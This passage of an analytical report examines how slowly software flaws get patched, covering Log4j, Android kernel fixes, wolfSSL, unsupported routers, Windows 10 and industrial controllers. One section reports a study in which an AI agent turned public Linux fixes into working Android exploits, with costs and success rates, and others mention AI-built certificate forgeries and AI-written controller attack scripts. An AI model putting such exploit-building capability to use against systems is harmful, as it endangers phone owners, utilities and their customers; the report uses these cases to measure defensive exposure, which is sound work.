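| Late 2022 | Up to 30% | DFRLab |
| 2023 | 23% | BestHub |
| 2025 | 13% | Sonatype |
| 2026 as a whole | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
| Latest count in 2026 | 10.3% | Woollacott |

The vulnerable share of downloads roughly halved in the first weeks, then took about four years to fall from nearly half to 13%. The latest count is 2.49 million vulnerable downloads out of almost 24.3 million. That total is close to the monthly average for 2025, so the count probably covers about a month.

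The last row gives a share of downloads, so it does not mean that one in ten users is still vulnerable. DFRLab mistakenly describes the 2022 figure as a share of users. Sonatype warns that downloads are "events, not installs or unique apps". Companies build software automatically, many times a day, and a badly configured build server downloads the same library again each time. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that the three largest cloud providers account for more than 86% of all downloads from Maven Central.

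The vulnerable version's share of downloads can be much higher than the share of companies using it. Suppose 990 companies each download the fixed version once and keep a copy, while ten companies each download the vulnerable version 11 times. The vulnerable version accounts for 110 of the 1,100 downloads, or 10%, but only 1% of the companies are using it.

The download share can also err in the other direction, by understating how many vulnerable systems are still in use. A records program that a hospital installed in 2020 and never updated downloads nothing from Maven Central. The systems in the never-patched share are therefore missing from the series, and the download share could fall to zero while they kept running. The series measures roughly how much of the software that developers are assembling today still includes the old flaw. It provides almost no information about software already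 installed.

Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring tools, found that 87% of organisations were running software with known, exploitable vulnerabilities. But an organisation with one forgotten test server counts the same in that figure as one with a thousand exposed machines.

Sonatype found that the vulnerable share of downloads in 2025 was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but only 9% in the United States and 8% in France and Brazil. It assigned downloads to countries by internet address, which can misplace a developer who uses a cloud server abroad, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Even so, a US survey could overstate how well patched the world is.

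Log4j is probably close to the best case for this kind of flaw, because security teams everywhere heard about it. A flaw in commons-lang, another very common Java library, was fixed in July 2025, but by the end of the year 99.88% of the component's downloads, more than 155 million, were still vulnerable. Fixing that flaw is less urgent because it can only crash a program, and the update is much harder because developers must rewrite parts of any program that uses the library. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, picked the example to make a point, but the contrast with Log4j is still large.

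### Flaws that return after repair

A system can also become vulnerable again after someone has fixed it, for example when a technician restores a server from an old backup or reinstalls a product from a saved copy. A developer can bring the flaw into a new project by copying a build file that still names the old version of Log4j. Sonatype describes this copying as common, and argues that organisations put risky components into new projects even as they clean up existing ones.

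Sonatype's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line* offers some evidence on how often the new projects start out flawed. It followed the same group of corporate customers, who paid for warnings about vulnerable components, from June 2022 to June 2026, and looked at the components in applications they began scanning after March 2024. When one of these applications took a vulnerable component from Maven Central, a lower-risk version was already available in nearly two-thirds of cases.

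Returning flaws change the arithmetic of patching. Suppose that each month an organisation fixes a share *a* of its vulnerable systems, while a share *b* of its fixed systems become vulnerable again. The exposed share stops falling when the two flows balance, which happens at

b/(a + b)

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 1%, the exposed share settles at about 4.8%, even though every system is eventually patched. Patching twice as fast would lower it to about 2.4%. Halving the rate at which flaws return, for instance by having build servers block known bad versions, would have the same effect and may well be cheaper.

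Many measurements miss flaws that return after being patched. Ul Haq and colleagues measured only up to the first release without the flaw, so a package that later brought the flaw back still counted as patched. A survival curve has the same problem unless the researchers treat each return as a new case. When an organisation reports a flaw as fixed, the report reflects only the state of its systems at the last scan.

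### Would a list of ingredients help?

The best-known proposed remedy is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a program. It would extend the kind of inventory that Equifax lacked to cover the components inside products an organisation buys. With an SBOM for every product, the hospital could have searched for Log4j on 10 December 2021 and found it in the records program within minutes.

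The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with organisations that already used software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a product's components. None reported using one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The SBOMs described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, so software could not search them reliably. CISA instead worked with researchers and vendors to compile a public list of affected products by hand.

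That evidence is from 2022, when few suppliers produced SBOMs, so it is not a fair test of the idea. Regulators and large buyers have since started to require them, as Sonatype notes. Some problems are harder to fix, however. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* found that checking a package's declared dependencies does not catch every copy of Log4j, because the code can be present without being declared. An SBOM compiled from those declarations would miss the same copies. And a product whose maker has gone out of business is unlikely ever to get an SBOM.

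Even a perfect SBOM does not fix the flaw. In the hospital example, an SBOM would let the records company jump the queue and save 40 days, and let the hospital isolate the program on the first day. But the hospital would still wait 90 days for an update, and someone at each organisation would have to read the list and act on it. Sonatype found that a safer version already existed for about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded. Developers could have looked that up without an SBOM, but mostly did not.

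SBOMs might improve measurement more than they speed up patching. If hospitals or power companies kept accurate SBOMs for the products they run, a regulator could find out how many of their installed machines still contain a vulnerable version of Log4j, including old systems that never download anything.

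## Consumer and network devices: fixes that arrive late and then stop

People who own a phone or a home router depend on its manufacturer for every fix. While a product is supported, owners wait for the manufacturer to adopt fixes that others have made to its software. After support ends, the fixes stop, but the device may keep working for years. If someone discovers a flaw after that date, close to 100% of the affected devices will never be patched.

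### Android phones: waiting for a fix that already exists

Android is built on the Linux kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart from one another. A kernel fix is public from the time Linux developers correct the newest kernel, but it goes through several more steps before it reaches a phone. The developers copy the fix into the older versions they still maintain. Google merges those versions into its Android branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and splits off dated release branches. The phone's maker then builds firmware, the software that runs the device, from one of the release branches.

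Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, measured this wait for flaws they had first shown to be exploitable. They narrowed 10,301 Linux flaws published between January 2024 and September 2026 to 152 that seemed to affect Android. For each one, they gave an AI agent the public fix and asked it to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual phone. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and had no web search, so it could not copy a published exploit. It triggered 38 of the flaws and turned 17 into working exploits that gave the app full control of the phone.

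A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent work and $321 in model fees. Including failures and screening, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. The agent also adapted nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, succeeding in 12 of 14 attempts. All of these attacks start from an app on the phone, so an attacker would first have to persuade the owner to install one or break into one already there.

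Shehada and Qian measured exposure by searching each release branch's change history for the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. They counted the days from the original Linux fix until the fix reached the branch or, for phones, until Google released Pixel firmware containing it. Where no fix had arrived, they counted to the end of the branch's support or the end of the study, so those counts are minimums. In the table, a pair is one flaw on one branch or one phone model.

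| What they measured | Pairs | Median delay after the Linux fix |
|---|---|---|
| Release branches that received the fix | 201 | 21.5 days |
| Those branches plus the ones without a fix | 397 | At least 71.4 days |
| Pixel phones that received the fix | 8 | 181 days |
| Pixel phones still without the fix | 9 | At least 154 days |

The first two rows have the same problem as Qualys' nine-day median. Among branches that received a fix, the typical wait was three weeks. Including the branches still without a fix more than triples that wait, and at least 44% of all pairs were still open after 90 days.

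Of the 196 unfixed branch pairs, 114 were on branches whose support ended before the fix arrived. Shehada and Qian left out another 661 pairs because support for those branches had ended before Linux developers wrote the fix. Those branches will presumably never get the fixes, but phones running them may still get them, because Google can move a phone to a newer branch. Four of the eight fixed phone pairs were fixed that way. The study does not estimate how many phones run each branch.

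By contrast, Google may have fixed some or all of the nine open phone pairs since the observations ended in mid-September 2026, because it was still releasing firmware for both models then.

The phone figures cover only two models, both made by Google, and with only eight fixed pairs, one or two unusual cases could move the median by weeks. Google controls both the Android branches and the Pixel firmware. Other manufacturers have to take the code from Google first, so they may well be slower, but the study did not test this. It stopped counting when Google released the firmware, so it leaves out the time owners take to install it.

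Even so, the individual cases show where the fixes were delayed. For one flaw, a fixed release branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older branch until at least 15 September. In those 76 days Google released three firmware versions for the phone, two of which updated the kernel without including this fix. An owner who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable. Across the study, 64.1% of Pixel firmware versions contained at least one of the 17 flaws that was already public when the firmware was released.

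These fixes may have arrived late partly because nobody had marked them as urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Google's Android Security Bulletins, the monthly notices that tell phone makers which flaws to fix. Shehada and Qian suggest that without such a notice, a fix waits for the next routine move to a newer branch. Publicity seems to help somewhat. Fixes for well-known flaws reached Pixel firmware a median of 96 days after a suitable Android version was available, compared with 161 days for the others, although this compares only three pairs with five. Even so, Google released the fixed firmware for one famous flaw, GhostLock, 62 days after a public explanation of how to exploit it on Android.

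Restricting an AI model might give defenders a head start of four to seven months, although the agent in this study did not need a restricted model. Of the eight phone pairs that were eventually fixed, half were still open 180 days after the Linux fix, so a head start of that length could easily run out before the phones were safe.

### A cryptography library in billions of devices

Many routers, cameras and household gadgets also contain shared libraries, but unlike Pixel phones, they don't get regular updates from a company with a large security team. One of the most common of these libraries is wolfSSL, open-source code that devices use to encrypt connections and check the identity of whatever they connect to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that billions of devices use it.

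In 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw (CVE-2026-5194) in how wolfSSL checks digital certificates, which show that a website or server is what it claims to be. To check a certificate, a device computes a digest, which is a fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and tests whether a trusted authority's signature matches it. An attacker can find a forgery that matches a short digest much more easily than one that matches a long digest. A 16-bit digest has only 65,536 possible values. Vulnerable versions of wolfSSL did not check that the digest was long enough. Anthropic's model built an exploit that forged certificates, which an attacker could use to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

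wolfSSL, the company that develops the library, says it fixed the flaw in one day. It released the fix on 8 April 2026 in version 5.9.1, which also fixed about 20 other flaws, according to *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026).

Nobody seems to have published how many devices need this fix or how many have received it. The often-repeated figure of five billion devices covers everything that contains wolfSSL, but the flaw affects only copies that verify certificates and were built with certain combinations of signature methods. Manufacturers choose these options when they build their firmware and rarely publish their choices. The number of vulnerable devices could be far below five billion and still be very large.

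Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, provides some evidence of the fix moving downstream, because it publishes the status of each flaw in each of its releases. In May 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed all three of its stable releases as vulnerable, and only the versions still under development had the fix. By mid-July, about three months after the upstream fix, an update described in Debian's *DLA-4683-1* had fixed one of the older releases. In August, Debian still listed its newest stable release as vulnerable and called the flaw a "Minor issue".

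wolfSSL rates the same flaw critical. The two ratings do not necessarily conflict, because wolfSSL has to consider every product that might use its library, while Debian has to decide whether the copies in its own system justify an urgent update.

For routers, the best evidence comes from OpenWrt, free firmware that can replace the manufacturer's own. Version 24.10.7 updated the wolfSSL encryption library to 5.9.1 and included three earlier wolfSSL updates, so even this actively maintained project had fallen several versions behind. Owners still have to install the new firmware.

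Evidence about commercial manufacturers is much weaker. In late May 2026, Hardening Lab's *Dispatch 007*, an unsigned security newsletter, could not confirm a firmware advisory about the flaw from Ubiquiti, Netgate, Fortinet or any other major network vendor. Some vendors may still have fixed the flaw by updating wolfSSL without mentioning it. OpenWrt's list of security fixes, for example, leaves out CVE-2026-5194 even though the release contains the corrected library, so anyone searching the list for that number would wrongly conclude that the routers were still vulnerable.

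By August wolfSSL had released version 5.9.2, which fixed about 30 more flaws, including one that the previous release had fixed only partly. Firmware that a manufacturer had spent the summer preparing with 5.9.1 was therefore out of date before it shipped. But one of the newly fixed certificate flaws first appeared in version 5.8.4, so devices with much older copies never had it.

A fixed software version hardly helps devices whose makers have stopped supporting them. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* warned that many older routers and appliances might never get the update.

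### Routers after the last update

On 7 May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into unsupported routers and selling access to them as proxies, machines that pass on other people's internet traffic. Fraud committed through a proxy appears to come from the router owner's address. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) says routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates.

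The attackers used versions of TheMoon, malicious software that does not need a password to infect a router. It scans the internet for routers with open ports, which are entry points reachable from outside, and sends a command to a vulnerable script on the router. The American Hospital Association (2025) noted in its summary of the warning that some of the infected routers had remote administration switched on. This setting lets an owner manage the router from elsewhere, and most households do not need it.

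The same week, US authorities announced charges against four people over two proxy services, Anyproxy and 5socks. The Justice Department alleged that the services had infected older routers worldwide without their owners' knowledge, and that 5socks advertised more than 7,000 proxies. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that subscriptions cost between $9.95 and $110 a month and that 5socks claimed to have been in business for over 20 years.

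A later operation shut down SocksEscort, a much larger service. CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort* reported that the service had offered access to about 369,000 internet addresses in 163 countries since 2020 and had taken $5.8 million from customers. That is about $16 per address, so this kind of business depends on breaking into devices very cheaply. There were probably fewer than 369,000 devices, because home connections often change address. Some may have been supported products that their owners had not updated.

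State-backed hackers also exploit routers that no longer get security updates. Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, hid the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure by sending its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. In January 2024 the US government said that most of the routers in this network, called the KV botnet, were Cisco and Netgear models that had reached end of support.

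Old firewalls and VPN gateways pose a more direct risk because they stand between the internet and an organisation's own network. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), by CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks whose other equipment is modern and supported.

The proxy networks matter for readiness because the victim of an attack may not own the unpatched device. A power company could install every fix on the day it came out and still face attackers who connect through a router in a nearby house. Blocking foreign addresses would not stop them. A readiness claim that covers only well-run organisations leaves out equipment that attackers use against them.

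Manufacturers sometimes learn of a serious flaw in an unsupported product and choose not to fix it. In January 2023 Cisco disclosed a critical flaw in four small-business router models that let an attacker get past the login page. Exploit code was already public, but Cisco said it would not release a fix because the routers had reached end of life. It advised owners to turn off remote management and block two ports, which can work but only helps owners who hear about the advice.

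Cisco had a reasonable case for its decision. Supporting a product means keeping engineers who know its code and maintaining test machines that still run it, and no company can do that forever for everything it has sold. But attackers can exploit a flaw in a discontinued router for as long as people keep using it.

### Why old routers stay in use

Owners have little reason to replace a router that still works. They see no change when support ends, or when the router is infected and used for a proxy service, which depends on a working connection. A new router costs them money, while most of the harm from the old one falls on other people.

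For devices like these, the length of support can matter more than the speed of patching. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer has long sold the same number of routers every year and supports each one for five years after purchase, while owners keep them for eight. Then 37.5% of the routers in use are out of support, and delivering every fix instantly would not change that share. Supporting each router for one more year would reduce it to 25%, and persuading owners to replace their routers a year earlier would reduce it to about 29%. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of support.

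Police operations do not change the share of routers that are vulnerable. When the authorities seize a proxy service's websites, its customers lose access, but the routers remain as vulnerable as before and another group can infect them. The FBI went further against the KV botnet. With a court's permission, it sent hundreds of infected US routers commands that deleted the malware and blocked its communications. But the FBI had no fix to install, so the protection lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which could then be infected again.

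Internet providers are in a better position to fix the routers they supply, because they know which customer has which model and can often update it remotely or send a new one. The telecoms company Lumen found that malicious software disabled more than 600,000 of one American provider's routers within three days in October 2023. The damaged routers needed new hardware, so the provider had to replace them, and customers had no internet connection until it did. Providers and customers face no such pressure when an unsupported router still works, and there is little public evidence of providers replacing such routers in large numbers.

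### Windows 10: security updates for those who sign up

End of support is partly a business decision, as Windows 10 shows. Microsoft ended regular support on 14 October 2025 but kept writing security fixes and offered them to customers who enrolled in an extension programme.

Under the terms Microsoft announced in 2025, consumers could get one more year of updates, through 13 October 2026, for $30 or for free if they met certain conditions. Companies could buy up to three more years, through October 2028. The first year was priced at $61 per PC and the price doubled each year, for a total of $427 per PC over three years.

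StatCounter estimated from website visits that roughly four in ten Windows PCs were still using Windows 10 in late 2025. The share has presumably fallen since. It includes PCs that still get fixes through the extension programme, because website visits don't reveal which PCs are enrolled, and it leaves out PCs that rarely or never go online.

Many of these PCs cannot officially move to Windows 11, which requires newer processors and security hardware. Their owners can pay for fixes where Microsoft allows it, buy a new computer, install a different operating system or go without fixes. For a household with a working PC, going without is the easiest choice and costs nothing at first, just as with a router. But fixes for Windows 10 exist, so a government could, in principle, pay Microsoft to give them to everyone. That may not be possible for a router whose maker has dismissed the engineers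 who understood it.

### An order to replace old devices

On 5 February 2026, the US agency CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires federal civilian agencies to replace unsupported edge devices on their networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out the steps, shown here with dates calculated from the day of issue.

| Deadline | What agencies have to do |
|---|---|
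| Immediately | Update devices running unsupported software if a supported version exists, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 (3 months) | Give CISA an inventory of the devices they have that are on its list of unsupported models |
| 5 February 2027 (12 months) | Remove devices on the list whose support has ended by that date, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
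| 5 August 2027 (18 months) | Remove all unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 (24 months) | Have a permanent process for finding devices that are about to lose support and removing them in time |

The order starts with an inventory, which Equifax did not have in 2017. CISA's list makes this easier, because an agency only has to look for known models rather than research the support date of every device it owns. The last step may matter most in the long run, because if it works, agencies will replace devices before support ends and the share of unsupported devices will stay near zero.

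The deadlines are long compared with how quickly attackers move. A firewall that had already lost support when CISA issued the directive can stay in place for another year if it is on the list, and 18 months if not. But agencies, which bear most of the cost, have to budget for new equipment, buy it and install it without cutting off their own networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects that agencies with a lot of old technology will have to replace entire systems, partly because other products they use were designed to work with the old devices.

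CISA cannot fine an agency that misses a deadline. It tracks compliance together with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The first removals are not due until February 2027, so it is too early to say how many devices the directive will remove.

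The directive also applies to only a small part of the installed base. It covers federal civilian agencies, including network equipment that contractors manage for them and services that others host for them. It exempts military systems, cloud services bought through FedRAMP (the government's approval programme for such services), and operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. State and local governments, private companies and households have no obligations under it, so it does not cover the home routers that TheMoon infected. Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, said that the agency "strongly encourages" organisations outside the federal government to do the same, according to CyberScoop.

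## Industrial control systems: machines that cannot be stopped for an update

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. In a pumping station, it might start a pump when the water in a storage tank falls below two metres and stop it when the water reaches five. Power companies use controllers to operate switches and breakers, and factories use them for valves, ovens and conveyor belts. CISA's order to replace unsupported edge devices does not cover this equipment, and its owners have some good reasons for updating it slowly.

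Operators watch the process and give commands on a screen called a human-machine interface. Engineers write the controller's program on an engineering workstation and load it over the network. An attacker who takes over either system can often control the machinery without breaking into the controller.

Controllers have to run without interruption for long periods, survive harsh conditions and respond within a predictable time. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that ordinary computers therefore cannot simply replace them. Owners also keep industrial equipment for a very long time. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software running inside systems that went into service 30 years ago. By the same arithmetic as for routers, if controllers were supported for 15 years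 and used for 30, half of them would be out of support.

### What an update costs a plant

Suppose the manufacturer of the pump controller releases a fix. Engineers first have to check that the new firmware works with their own program, the operators' screens and equipment from other suppliers. To install it, they generally have to stop the control program, so the station needs another way to keep up the water pressure. *Challenges and Opportunities in Securing the Industrial Internet of Things* (2021) describes extensive testing as typical and notes that many companies then wait for their next planned maintenance window. If a plant shuts down once a year and fixes come out at random times, the average wait is six months, even when everyone does their job.

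Engineers also worry that a machine will not restart after an update. Unlike a failed office computer, whose user can borrow another one, a failed pump controller may leave customers without water pressure while a technician drives to an unstaffed site, perhaps carrying a spare part that is no longer sold.

Lee (2026) explains in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that some equipment is certified only for a defined set of software, so its owner cannot easily change that software. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an article by an engineer with more than 20 years in security, mentions a controller whose vendor went out of business in 2014 and a pressure-booster station that nobody can take offline during a heat wave.

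Industrial plants also have to wait for suppliers to release fixes, the same delay that slowed the Log4j fixes. According to *ICSPatch* (2022), at least 80 manufacturers use one control platform, Codesys, which supports more than 400 devices. If Codesys has a flaw, dozens of manufacturers may have to release their own fixes before plant owners can schedule a shutdown to install them.

Engineers can sometimes update a control system without stopping the machinery. A plant with two redundant controllers can update one while the other runs. *ICSPatch* proposes hotpatching, which corrects a control program in memory without interrupting it. But many small sites have no second controller, and a hotpatch still needs testing because any mistake would affect running machinery.

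Hospitals have similar trouble with scanners and other medical equipment, because installing an ordinary Windows update can void a device's certification. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, according to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Lee adds that a significant minority of the health service's systems ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect medical and industrial devices to become more exposed as AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into an exploit.

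### Three kinds of "unpatchable"

People call a controller unpatchable for quite different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| Condition | Example | What would remove the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fix exists but the owner has not installed it | A controller waiting for the annual shutdown | Installing the fix |
| No fix exists | A controller whose manufacturer has closed | Replacing the controller |
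| The design is insecure | A controller that obeys commands from anyone | A different protocol, often with new equipment |

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the oldest large measurement of how quickly industrial controllers are patched. It tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices that were visible from the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. This is close to the rate for desktop programs, for which Lohn and Jackson's formula gives 34% patched after 60 days.

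Some controllers stay unpatched for many years. In 2025 Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for equipment that answered on 15 common industrial protocols. They found about 1,200 Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely. The flaw had been public since January 2018. Rockwell also still let customers download a firmware version with a different known flaw, which it had fixed in 2021, apparently without issuing a warning about it. Siemens' customers did somewhat better, but about half of the S7-1200 controllers in the scan still lacked security updates.

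Both studies cover only devices exposed to the public internet. Owners who leave a controller exposed may well be careless about patching too, so these figures could make the industry look worse than it is.

The most recent figures on flaws with no fix come from Dragos, which sells industrial security software and services. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 25% of advisories about industrial flaws in 2025 contained neither a patch nor any other mitigation. SecurityBrief US gives 26% from the same research. The share without a patch could be higher, because some advisories offer only a workaround. The 25% figure also counts an advisory about a rare product the same as one about a controller found in thousands of plants. Dragos adds that it several times told manufacturers about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public disclosure.

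Insecure designs are the hardest to deal with. Modbus TCP, one of the most widely used industrial protocols, lets one machine read and change values in another machine's memory. A message might tell a controller to set a value to 1, which opens a valve. The protocol has no authentication, so the controller cannot check who sent the message. In 2024, the FrostyGoop malware sent Modbus commands that turned off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

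A patch cannot fix a controller's failure to check who sent a command, because the controller was designed that way. If a manufacturer changed the controller to require proof of identity, every screen and workstation that communicates with it would have to change too. Siemens made a similar change in 2014, when it added authentication and encryption to the protocol its newer controllers use. The older S7-300 controllers could not take the update, so they remain open to forged commands even with the latest firmware.

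Such designs are common. About a fifth of the Modbus devices in Rodda and Mavroudis' scan identified themselves, producing 4,967 responses. That implies roughly 25,000 exposed Modbus devices, more than a third of all the equipment they found. Strangers could still send commands to these devices even if their owners installed every available fix.

### How many controllers can strangers reach?

A controller with an insecure design is only as safe as the network around it, so the number of controllers that outsiders can reach matters at least as much as the number without patches. Estimates of how many are reachable vary greatly. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) and Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) both come from companies that sell security products.

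| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices answering on 15 industrial protocols | 68,243 |
| Censys | Internet hosts running industrial control services and tools | About 134,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Devices related to operational technology | Nearly 20 million |

The largest count is about 150 times the middle one, a gap that must come mostly from differences in what each company counts as industrial. None of the three counts shows how many machines are vulnerable. Some of the devices counted are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and scanners do not recognise every honeypot. In August 2026 Censys (2026) removed from its figures hosts that were probably not real industrial devices.

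The trend is more informative, because Censys compares its own counts over time. The number of exposed hosts rose by about 4% between 2024 and early 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that hacking campaigns and newly disclosed flaws had barely reduced exposure.

One reason may be that nobody can notify the owners. About 70% of the hosts Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, often because a pump house or remote well has no other connection. When researchers look up the IP address, they find the mobile carrier, which has no authority over the controller and no working relationship with the utility that runs it.

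### Protecting a controller without patching it

The most direct compensating control is to take the controller off the public internet. Remote staff then sign in to a secure gateway, which connects to the controller for them. This keeps out strangers who find their targets with a scanning service. It fails if there is another way in, such as a cellular modem that a contractor installed and nobody recorded, or if attackers steal the gateway password. Dragos found compromised credentials for gateways or VPNs in 73% of all the incidents it has investigated.

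A complete air gap, with no connection to any other network, is difficult to maintain. Lee writes that staff and contractors set up temporary connections to move data or fix a problem, and that these tend to become semi-permanent.

Network zones limit the damage when an intruder gets into the company's office network. A controller normally communicates with only a few machines, so its owner can list those connections and block all others. But an intruder who takes over the engineering workstation can still reach the controller through an allowed connection. Zones also have to be set up properly, and Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. Its customers are not a random sample, and they may be better or worse protected than average.

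One-way gateways, also called data diodes, have hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A plant can use one to send readings to the office, and commands physically cannot come back the same way. This rules out remote control, so a utility that runs unstaffed pumping stations from a central office cannot use one for that link. According to Lee, people also bypass one-way gateways when they become inconvenient.

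If outside machines do need to send commands, a firewall in front of the controller can inspect each message and discard those that match a known attack. Security companies call this virtual patching. Lee recommends it, and his employer, Cisco, sells such firewalls. It helps when an available fix has to wait for a shutdown, because the controller can keep running. It does little against an attack that nobody has described yet. It also works poorly for insecure designs, because an attacker's command to open a valve can look exactly like an operator's. The owner can restrict such commands to certain machines, but an attacker may control one of those.

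Many controllers also have a key switch. In the "run" position, it blocks changes to the program, settings and firmware. Someone then has to travel to the site for each legitimate change, which makes it tempting to leave the switch in the position that allows remote changes. If an intruder has altered the program, switching to "run" protects the altered version, so engineers have to check the program first.

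The last resort is to run the plant by hand, which can keep water flowing after attackers get in. This takes a lot of people, since staffing ten pumping stations around the clock means filling 30 eight-hour shifts a day. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

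Operators also have to know that something is wrong before they can take over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a US government advisory of 22 July 2026 on Iranian hackers who had altered controllers' programs, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies."

### Would patches have stopped the July 2026 water attacks?

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, says water utilities in at least seven US states had reported incidents since 27 July 2026. The attackers connected to MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, set new passwords and changed the controllers' network addresses. Operators could no longer monitor some of their equipment or, in some cases, control it.

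Cyberattacks on water systems caused some utilities to lose water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and caused flooding at others. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone. Some places issued boil-water notices, but officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

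Patches would probably not have prevented most of this. The FBI and EPA describe attackers "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests that at least some controllers had none. An attacker does not need an exploit to change the settings of a controller without a password. The notice mentions no software flaw and does not recommend patching the controllers, though it does advise owners to update the modems that connect them and to plan for replacing equipment that has reached end of life.

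This conclusion is uncertain because the notice does not explain how the attackers got into each site. Rodda and Mavroudis had found many MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a serious unpatched flaw the year before, and an attacker could have used that flaw even at a utility that had set passwords.

Taking the controllers off the internet would have blocked the route the FBI and EPA describe, whether or not the attackers used a flaw. A key switch in the run position should also have blocked changes to the settings. The harm at each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation.

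But by 7 April, US agencies had warned that attackers were exploiting internet-connected Rockwell controllers, and the EPA had advised water systems to take immediate steps to limit their exposure, according to an EPA alert republished by the Virginia Department of Health (2026). The July attacks began at least 111 days later. Compensating controls, like patches, take time to apply, because someone at each utility has to read the advice, find the controller and change the connection. The FBI and EPA also note that outside contractors set up similar networks for several utilities, so an attacker who gets into one can use the same method at others.

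Patching matters more in other campaigns. In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* warned that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers. The scripts imitated monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies said the attackers could use known flaws as well as weak or default passwords. Their list of measures put installing critical patches second, after making an inventory. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

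### The case for waiting

Plant operators often argue that an untested patch can cause the outage it is supposed to prevent. The agencies' Siemens advisory partly supports this view. It calls for owners to install critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test every update in a development environment before using it in production.

Updates can crash the systems they are installed on, as happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including machines at hospitals and airports. Evidence from industrial plants is harder to find. Tofino Security's *Patching for SCADA and ICS Security*, a security vendor's well-known account of why operators hesitate to patch, relies on a study of faulty fixes in operating systems rather than on a count of plants that patches have shut down.

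Whether a plant should wait to patch a controller depends partly on how likely an attack is in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, patching today requires an extra shutdown costing $50,000 and carries a 2% chance of a failed restart costing $1 million, for an expected cost of $70,000. Patching at the planned shutdown in six months adds no cost, but the plant must accept some chance of a $5 million attack before then. Spending $20,000 to isolate the controller during the wait would block nine in ten attacks.

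| Choice | Expected cost if the chance of attack is 1% | Expected cost if the chance of attack is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Wait | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Isolate the controller and wait | $25,000 | $35,000 |

At a 1% chance of attack, a sensible operator waits rather than patches. At 3%, waiting costs more than twice as much as patching, so advice that was sound a few years ago can become wrong as attacks grow more likely, even if nothing at the plant changes. Isolation is the cheapest option in both cases, but only if it blocks nine attacks in ten.

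The example includes only the plant's own costs. An outage also harms customers, whether an attack or a bad patch causes it. But engineers choose when to install a patch and can have staff standing by, while attackers can choose the worst moment and hit many plants at once.

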